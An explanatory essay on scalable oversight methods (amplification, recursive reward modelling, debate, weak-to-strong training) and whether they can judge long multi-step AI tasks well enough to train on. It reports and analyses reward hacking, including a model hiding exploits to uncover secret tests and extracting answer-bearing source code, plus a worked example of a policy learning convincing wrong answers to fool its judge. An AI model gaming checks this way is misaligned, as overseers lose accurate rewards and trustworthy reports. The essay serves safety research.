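# Can scalable oversight supervise very complex multi-step tasks well enough to train models on them?

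## What it takes to train a model by feedback

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work the supervisor could not reliably judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) applies the term to systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed methods for giving accurate feedback on such work, including task decomposition, which splits a task into parts that people can check, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Accurate feedback matters because developers shape the behaviour of language models largely by rewarding good work, which depends on judging that work correctly.

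### How feedback changes a model

Reinforcement learning from feedback runs as a loop. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a task and makes several attempts at it. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a piece of software, gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that attempts with above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest version, an attempt y at a task x moves the weights in proportion to

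(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward across attempts, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy responds to x with y. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.

The quality of the work enters the formula only through r, so the judge has to give better attempts higher rewards. If it gives a bad answer a high reward, the algorithm makes that answer more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, r − b is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

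In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. People are far too slow to score every attempt in a training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons and use it to score the attempts instead. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. The reward model reproduces people's mistakes and adds some of its own.

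Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human comparisons with the judgments of a model, usually one that follows written instructions about what counts as good. This is cheap and fast, but training then depends on whether that model can judge the work. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward instead, by running the policy's code against a set of tests or comparing its final answer with a known one. This method suits mathematics and programming, but it can't be used for tasks where no such check exists.

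### Which tasks are hard to judge

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, so experts agree on whether an attempt succeeded. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Recognising what is in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes a shape a bus.

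Fuzziness alone does not prevent training, because people can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that current models write fluently because people recognise good prose reliably enough to reward it.

Training by feedback runs into trouble on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement of the result is systematically wrong. For example, a researcher might plant a hidden goal in a small model and run an experiment on it. Reviewers must then judge how much the result reveals about whether a far more capable model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and they can easily all err in the same direction. Whether they share a bias matters more than how often they err. Random errors tend to cancel over many attempts, so good work still gets a higher reward on average, and the remedy is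 more data. If the reviewers share a bias, the model just learns that bias more thoroughly as data is added.

Even expert judgments can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. They eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could wait for that correction, but training a model requires rewards during the run.

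Tasks of many steps tend towards this end of the spectrum, most obviously because they are long. The trajectory of an AI agent, meaning the full record of its actions and observations, can run to thousands of entries, and an overseer who reads all of it may spend more time than the agent saved. Length is not a problem if the work divides into independent parts. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what was tried before.

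The overseer may also lack the expertise a step requires, and may not realise it. A research direction may take a year to prove unproductive, long after the policy was rewarded for choosing it. The overseer may also never see some of the agent's choices. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent probes another model for bad behaviour. Even in this seemingly well-defined task, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a trajectory and how to present the results. Every sentence in its report could be accurate, and the report could still mislead because of the tests it left out.

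### How long the tasks now are

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as each task's length. It then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

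METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

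Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

The type of task is a more serious limit for oversight. METR designed its original suite around clear criteria that software can score, so the headline figures come mostly from work that needs oversight least. METR found that performance drops substantially under holistic scoring. Figures from real work are also lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work with an extrapolation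 of METR's chart. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The 80% reliability requirement explains part of the difference from METR's headline number, but it doesn't explain the 133-fold gap, because both figures in that comparison use it. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

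METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. One reason models lag on these tasks, according to the same article, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is plausible, but real work also differs from benchmarks in that it draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, which METR's tasks deliberately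 leave out.

### What "well enough to train" means

We can now state the question precisely. Suppose a policy performs long tasks, and no overseer can reliably judge its work unaided. Is there an affordable procedure whose verdicts, used as the reward throughout training, would make the policy better at those tasks, as a fully informed expert would measure it?

An oversight procedure can be useful without being good enough to train on. The weakest requirement is that an overseer makes fewer mistakes with the procedure than without it, which may help someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. Training requires scores that rank attempts at the same task correctly, with better work scoring higher on average. A judge can improve a great deal with help and still rank attempts wrongly on the cases that matter. The most demanding requirement is that the ranking stays correct as the policy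 changes in response to it, because a judge who is accurate on today's answers may not be accurate on the answers that training will produce.

The danger is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the feedback instead of doing the task well. It can look like progress. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 66, of which 54 are correct and 12 (18%) are wrong. Now suppose training teaches the policy to write its wrong answers more convincingly, until the judge accepts 80% of them. The judge then accepts 86 answers, of which 32 (37%) are wrong, so the policy earns more reward even though it still answers only 60% correctly.

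| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30% | 80% |
| Answers that earn the reward | 66% | 86% |
| Wrong answers among those that earn it | 18% | 37% |

Reward has risen by 20 points, but the policy is no better at the task. The verdicts have also lost most of their value. An accepted answer had an 82% chance of being correct before training and has a 63% chance afterwards, barely more than the 60% a person would get by accepting every answer.

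Training might go this way because a convincing wrong answer is rewarded almost as often as a correct one, and on a hard task it may be far easier to produce. In this example, the judge accepts 30% of the model's initial wrong answers, 80% of convincing wrong answers and 90% of correct answers. Once wrong answers have become convincing, the extra reward for being correct shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10. The judge still ranks correct answers above wrong ones on average, so it would pass a test that measures only ranking.

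This can happen without the policy intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same effect in research work. They argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The size of the effect has to be measured by experiment, and it varies with the judge and the task.

Models can also exploit automatic checks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating, but a reward based only on the final check would have given it full credit.

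### Testing oversight while experts can still check it

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know which answers were right, and they won't be able to rely on experts for this once models outperform every expert available. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a workaround called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work or correct answers out of the model. They can use whatever AI help the oversight method provides but can't consult the experts, who only score the result at the end. The non-experts stand in for future experts, who will have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

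In an early demonstration in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, and from QuALITY, which asks about long passages that the participants had too little time to read properly. Participants could chat with a language model that was often unreliable. With its help, they did substantially better than either they or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues called this chat a "trivial baseline strategy" and took the result as a sign that scalable oversight can be studied. The result meets the requirement that people do better with help than without it. But the experiment did not use the participants' answers to train the model, so it leaves open whether their judgement would have stayed reliable under training.

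Bowkis and colleagues recommend much the same design for research tasks. They also propose taking known answers from research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data cutoff, so that the experimenter has the solution but the model cannot have read it.

To find out whether feedback is good enough for training, an experimenter has to go further, train a policy on it and measure what comes out. A common score for this is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023:

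PGR = (performance with the method − weak baseline) ÷ (performance with true labels − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the performance the method has to improve on, such as a weak supervisor's. Performance with true labels is what the same policy reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the baseline is 60%, training on true labels gives 90% and training on the method's feedback gives 80%, the method has recovered 20 of 30 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.67. A score of 1 means that training on the feedback worked as well as training on true labels, and a negative score means that the result fell below the baseline. PGR divides by the gap between the baseline and performance with true labels, so when that gap is small, a little noise changes the score a lot.

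Performance gap recovered (PGR) requires true labels at both ends of the gap, so nobody can compute it for a task that no expert can mark. Where it can be computed, it shows failures that the reward hides. In the example of the convincing wrong answers, suppose the baseline is the policy's starting accuracy of 60%, and training on true labels again gives 90%. The reward rises from 66% to 86%, but PGR is zero because accuracy is still 60%.

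## The view that hard tasks can be split into parts people can judge

A judge who sees only a finished answer may accept one that is convincing but wrong. Supporters of task decomposition therefore want to base the reward on people's judgments of smaller parts of the task, or of a claim about its result. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed three training procedures from this idea: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate.

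### The case for decomposition

The case starts from the observation that checking work is often easier than doing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that this holds for many tasks people want AI to do. Peer reviewers, for instance, assess papers that would have taken them far longer to write. In computer science, problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly. For example, finding a route through a road network that visits every town exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

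The assumption that checking is easier than answering fails for bare yes-or-no answers, because checking a "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

Some work is too large for anyone to check at once, even with an explanation. Supporters add that a large claim usually rests on smaller claims, which rest on smaller ones still, so a person could check one link at a time. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this factored cognition. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the central hypothesis that workers who each make a small contribution, without knowing the big picture, can together solve hard problems. Its example is a person who knows no theoretical physics and has 15 minutes to answer a research question about supersymmetry.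 This person would fail alone, but the hypothesis is that 100 assistants with 15 minutes each would help, and that giving each assistant 100 assistants of their own would help more.

Human organisations are the main evidence that hard tasks can be split up in this way, since companies and scientific fields do things that none of their members could do alone. AI systems may find it easier to work together than people do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting careers, and that they can work one after another when a task does not allow them to work in parallel. The collaboration can also be useful for training even if it is very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their joint answer is still a better example for the model to learn from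 than anything it could produce by itself.

One example will show how the three procedures differ. Suppose an AI agent analyses survey data on 10,000 workers, half of whom took a training course. It returns 3,000 lines of code, a statistical model and a report that the course raised earnings by 8%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, motivate their work with a similar case, an agent's research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions that each have several plausible options, and it has unwritten requirements, such as that the agent shouldn't compute hundreds of statistics and then report only the most surprising ones.

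Suppose too that the analysis contains a serious error that nothing in the report would lead a reader to suspect. The agent's code deleted 1,200 workers whose earnings were blank, 900 of whom had taken the course. According to the survey's documentation, a blank means the worker earned nothing that year. Restoring these workers lowers average earnings by 18% among those who took the course and by 6% among the rest, which turns the 8% gain into a loss of about 6%.

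### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the model, and the model learns to give the same answers unaided. Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side:

1. A person takes a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. After several rounds of this, the person writes an answer to the original question.
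2. A second model studies records of these sessions and learns to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of the main model, answers many more questions.
4. The main model trains on those questions and answers, learning to produce each answer in one go.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that the model can answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions too. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate those an enormous team of people would have given.

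Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one of them, a rule sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the model must work out where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. Applying the rule 16 times is the same as applying it 8 times and then another 8, so a model that can handle 8 applications can learn to handle 16, and then 32. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the tests show that the loop can work when good splits are available, but not whether people can find such splits for real tasks.

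In the data analysis, the person has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It helps to ask whether the code does what the report describes, whether the workers left in the data represent those in the survey, and whether the statistical model suits the problem. By this stage the AI model should have learned to answer the second question, because in earlier rounds the person split questions like it into smaller ones: how many workers each step deleted, which group those workers belonged to, and what a blank entry means.

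The person judges which subquestions matter and what conclusion the answers support, without ever reading the code. These judgments often depend on values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, where someone has to decide how to weigh cost against usefulness and which risks are acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these values from how the person combines the answers.

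As described, the procedure trains a model to answer questions. To train the agent that does the analysis, developers would turn the combined answer into a reward. Christiano and colleagues expect this step to be necessary in many important applications, but they did not test it. The splitting takes place only during training, and the final model may reach its answers by shortcuts. This keeps the model fast, but a user can't inspect the chain of subquestions behind an answer.

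### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling extends ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person still evaluates the work, but gets better help at each stage. Leike and colleagues first train an agent, A₁, on a task that people can judge alone. A₁ then helps people judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps them judge the work of A₃, and so on. The help might be a summary, a relevant fact or the solution to a small problem. Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate.

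Training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, would require someone to read and assess whole novels, which is slow and expensive. Helpers could summarise the plot, track how each character develops and check the grammar. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they could also judge whether a helper had done it well.

For the data analysis, A₁ might learn to report what each step of a program does to a dataset. A person can check its reports by running a step on a few rows. A₂ learns to review other people's analyses, and the person scores its reviews with A₁'s help. For example, the person can use A₁'s count to check a claim that the code deleted mostly workers who took the course. A₃ does the analysis itself, and the person scores it after reading A₂'s review.

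A person therefore judges the work at every stage, but relies more and more on what the helpers report. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. The chief executive can then direct work that no one person could do or even assess quickly. The comparison also shows a weakness, because a chief executive who gets misleading reports from below may have no independent way to find out.

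### Debate

In debate, a model's opponent decides which part of its work the judge should examine. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models, which can be copies of the same one. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and models that train by playing against each other should learn to do so.

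"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters don't discuss beaches, prices or the weather in Hawaii. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can settle. A debater who switches to another line concedes.

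In the data analysis, one debater defends the conclusion and the other attacks it. The attacker says the code removed 900 workers who took the course and only 300 who didn't. The defender replies that these workers had missing data, and that analysts normally delete such records. The attacker then quotes the line in the survey's documentation that defines a blank as zero earnings. The judge reads that line and decides for the attacker, without looking at the statistical model or the rest of the code. If the defender had won, this would have been evidence that the whole analysis was sound, because a strong opponent would have attacked its weakest point.

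Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose a debater claims to know how many of the first million numbers are prime. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests.

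Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, q the question, x the first debater's statement and y the reply. The first debater wins a two-step debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further step adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough steps, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer, without a debate, reaches only NP. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy, since it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Later work found arguments in which a debater with realistic limits cannot locate the error.

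The three procedures are closely related in theory, though they divide the work differently in practice. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling with the same alternating formula, and Irving and colleagues show that amplification corresponds to another definition of PSPACE.

| | Who splits the task | What the person judges | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The person, later a model that imitates the person | Which subquestions to ask and what the answers add up to | The combined answer, as an example to imitate or as a reward |
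| Recursive reward modelling | The person, possibly with suggestions from helper models | The finished work, using the helpers' reports | A reward model that predicts the person's verdicts |
| Debate | The debaters, through what they choose to dispute | The last disputed claim, and so who won | Winning or losing |

Debate has an advantage over amplification when the key subquestion is hard to find. In amplification, the person or their imitator has to think of asking what a blank entry means, whereas debate rewards the opponent for thinking of it. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training its question-asking model to expose inconsistencies.

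### What the case assumes

All three procedures assume that good ways to split a task exist. *AGISF Week 4* questions this by citing a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who worked together online with expert coordination. Adding more players did not make up for what each one lacked. METR's debugging example raises the same doubt, since each new problem makes sense only in light of earlier fixes. Christiano and colleagues could reply that their copies may work in sequence and together need to do only slightly better than a single copy. That answers the objection about working in parallel, but each copy must still learn enough from the one before it.

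A split also has to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects one aspect of the work, the agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. A gap is therefore far more harmful in training than in a single review. If nobody asks which workers the code deleted, a one-off reviewer misses one error, but an agent in training can learn that deleting inconvenient workers carries no penalty. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to split the evaluation and another could look for omissions.

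The parts must also be easier to judge than the whole. A judge can learn what a blank entry means from one line of documentation, but may need expertise at every level to decide whether a statistical model is appropriate. Irving and colleagues consider a debate about a mathematical proof of several thousand pages, which narrows the dispute to one inference about concepts the judge has never encountered. The judge might still be able to check the inference's logic, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on that check. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Splitting the task won't remove a prejudice that the judge brings to every part.

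Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* that splitting a task into simpler subtasks shifts more of the difficulty to combining them. They recommend subtasks that take roughly human-level intelligence to understand and check.

Correct verdicts on the parts must also produce a correct verdict on the whole. Li and colleagues call the rule that combines them an aggregator. The simplest one accepts a claim only if every supporting claim is true. This rule is logically safe, but a single mistaken verdict can change the result. If a judge is right about each of 20 supporting claims 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge gets all 20 right only about 67% of the time. A majority vote tolerates more errors, but a majority of weak studies can be wrong. Irving and colleagues say that debate works perfectly when a simple operation such as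 addition combines the evidence, as it does with the primes, but that they don't know whether it works in general. An overseer may have to combine evidence in a less simple way, such as by weighing a doubtful model choice against a large dataset.

Errors can also accumulate in recursive reward modelling, because A₁'s mistakes affect the rewards that train A₂, and A₂'s mistakes affect the rewards that train A₃. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the process would correct such errors or magnify them. They suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes.

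Lastly, a model trained on judgments of parts has to behave well on the whole task. Mai and colleagues call this part-to-complete generalisation, and illustrate it with an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent can correctly ask each person for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table, so a judge who saw these subtasks separately would approve all of them. But the agent could combine them badly, by booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looking for one that suits the whole group.

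Mai and colleagues hope that the model will learn the intent behind the verdicts on the parts and apply it to the whole, but they offer no experiment to test this. They also propose restricting how the model may combine subtasks and showing the judge a summary of the complete solution. Their training procedure includes an automatic check that the complete solution is correct. Fuzzy tasks have no such check, so training on them would depend more on the model generalizing from the parts to the whole.

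### Who pursues the approach now

Google DeepMind works mainly on the theory of debate. Irving's original result needed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which a polynomial number is enough, so the effort grows far more slowly with the size of the problem. Li and colleagues (2026), including DeepMind's Jonah Brown-Cohen, prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, provided that the task can be split so that the result doesn't depend on small errors in the parts. These theorems identify the winning strategy, but they model human judgment as a fixed source of answers and don't establish that a neural network would learn that strategy in training.

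The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute took up that wider problem in an agenda published in May 2025, which focuses initially on using scalable oversight to train honest AI. The team chose honesty because people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and because a deceptive system could hide information that matters for safety. The team wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process produces the desired behaviour given enough resources, such as good human data and training time.

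The agenda uses debate as its example. A developer would have to show that training taught the models to play the game well, that playing it well means answering correctly, that the models behave similarly after deployment, and that answering correctly most of the time is enough for safety. The case for decomposition supports only the second claim, so the developer needs separate evidence for the other three. UK AISI also concedes that systematic errors by human judges remain an open problem, and these errors are what make a task hard to supervise. Even a successful guarantee would allow a small rate of failure, and a sufficiently advanced model might choose where the failures occur.

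Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist, now leads research at Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They want good reason to be confident that a system is aligned before anyone trains a superintelligence. They plan to combine scalable oversight with several other lines of research, partly because the theory of debate is useless if practical training can't reach the honest strategy. They aim to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, but don't expect to prove them for neural networks themselves.

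The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Resolution reported its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026). Irving said the purpose was either to speed up progress towards well-founded confidence or to find evidence of the obstacles to it. Irving is still fairly hopeful, and strongly disagreed in an August conference debate that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

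Paul Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, is more guarded. He thinks that building better graders and fixing reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

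## The view that training on checkable tasks is enough

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are all meant to produce an accurate verdict on the hard task itself. Some researchers think developers don't need one. They would reward a model on tasks that someone can check and rely on it to do well on other tasks too, which is called generalisation.

The survey analysis from the previous section shows how this might work. A developer can't easily tell whether an agent has analysed a real survey correctly, but can write a program that invents surveys. The program might set a training course's effect on earnings at 3%, generate workers' records to match, leave earnings blank for anyone out of work, and explain the blanks in the documentation. Software can then score the agent by how close its estimate is to 3%. An agent that deletes the blank rows will score badly, so training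 on many invented surveys should teach it to look up what a blank means. The developer then gives it the real survey, for which nobody knows the true effect, and expects it to take the same care.

### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Supporters of this view deny that tasks divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable ones. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

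- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Tasks can have each property to varying degrees. Sudoku has most of them, whereas a claim that a new diet improves health has few, since testing it would take years. Preparation can also make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem and the invented surveys do for data analysis.

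Wei concludes that AI will become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. In the essay *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) is more optimistic about tasks that are harder to verify. He argues that "the standard techniques still work, they just take longer", and that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks.

Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors, and a developer can reduce them by paying for more reviews. If 25 reviewers each pick the better of two reports 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority picks the better report about 85% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each reviewer prefer the worse report 60% of the time, the majority picks the worse one about 85% of the time. Todd's argument therefore works for tasks whose checks are slow, expensive or noisy, but not for hard-to-supervise ones.

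Some tasks may also look uncheckable only because nobody has built a check for them. Todd's example is research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. In one benchmark, a model designs experiments to improve some result and is measured by how much computing power it needs to reach a given level. A model with better taste needs less. A commentary on LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, adds that more work becomes checkable if one includes checks on the components of a task. Nobody can look up the true effect of a real training course, for instance, but software can check whether the agent's code runs and whether its worker counts match the survey's documentation.

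### Why skill might carry over

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects reinforcement learning to repeat the history of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. He made the comparison in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and the model didn't generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from pages across the web and began to handle patterns it had never seen. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

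Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds these tasks to make models generalise, so the tasks don't need to cover every skill a user might want.

Patel objected that people who believed in generalisation would not care so much whether a task can be verified. Amodei replied: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He was "almost certain" that there is a reliable path to the remaining tasks, but had some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel. If the approach fell short, he expected models to master everything verifiable but only some of the rest.

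This view is most plausible where checkable tasks share skills with tasks that are harder to check. Debugging a program and analysing a survey, for example, both involve reading documentation, testing hypotheses and dropping the ones that turn out to be wrong. Rewarding a model for doing these things when it debugs may therefore lead it to do them when it analyses a survey. It is less clear which checkable task would teach a model to judge whether a research question is worth a year's work.

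### Drawing out what the model already knows

Training doesn't have to teach a skill the model already has. A large model is pretrained on a great deal of expert writing, so it may be able to handle missing earnings data as economists do. The pretraining text also includes a lot of bad analysis, and the model learns to predict both. Feedback might then only need to indicate which kind of work the developer wants, and even a rough judge may be able to do that.

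Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. According to a LessWrong post, *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, the scalable oversight methods in the previous section are meant to make the overseer stronger, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the overseer weak and is meant to make the model generalise correctly from imperfect labels.

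In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, described how this might produce an honest model. People would label statements as true or false where they can judge, making some mistakes. The model would learn the concept of truth from these labels and apply it to harder statements.

Suppose people label 1,000 statements and get 800 right. A model will match 800 of the labels if it has learned to identify which statements are true, but all 1,000 if it has learned to predict what these people believe, so it scores higher in the second case. The method works only if the model learns the difference between true and false more readily than it learns the labellers' mistakes. That is more likely when the mistakes are scattered than when they follow a pattern the model can learn.

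Leike thought that either weak-to-strong training or scalable oversight could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected developers to combine them. For example, people could compare answers with AI help, and developers could train the strongest available model on those comparisons as the reward model.

### Letting each generation judge the next

People may not need to judge the most capable models if they can train a trustworthy model that is slightly better than they are. That model could judge its successor, which could judge the one after it. In recursive reward modelling, a person still gives the verdict at each stage, but under this approach a trusted model eventually does this instead.

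OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed the plan that July in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He later moved to Anthropic and defended the same strategy in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), under the heading "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He argues that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. He expects them to be able to judge such a model because alignment research is their own field, so they can still understand its work.

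In the 2023 essay, Leike estimated how far existing techniques might reach, measured in factors of ten of effective pretraining compute. The target was a model up to four factors of ten beyond human level, a figure Leike called a rough educated guess. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one of these factors, and the fact that checking is easier than doing might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the last one or two.

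Some evidence supported the allowance for checking. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, its workers could evaluate answers from models with about 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute as the models whose answers they could match. Leike put superintelligence more than ten factors of ten beyond human level, and left that gap for the automated researchers to handle.

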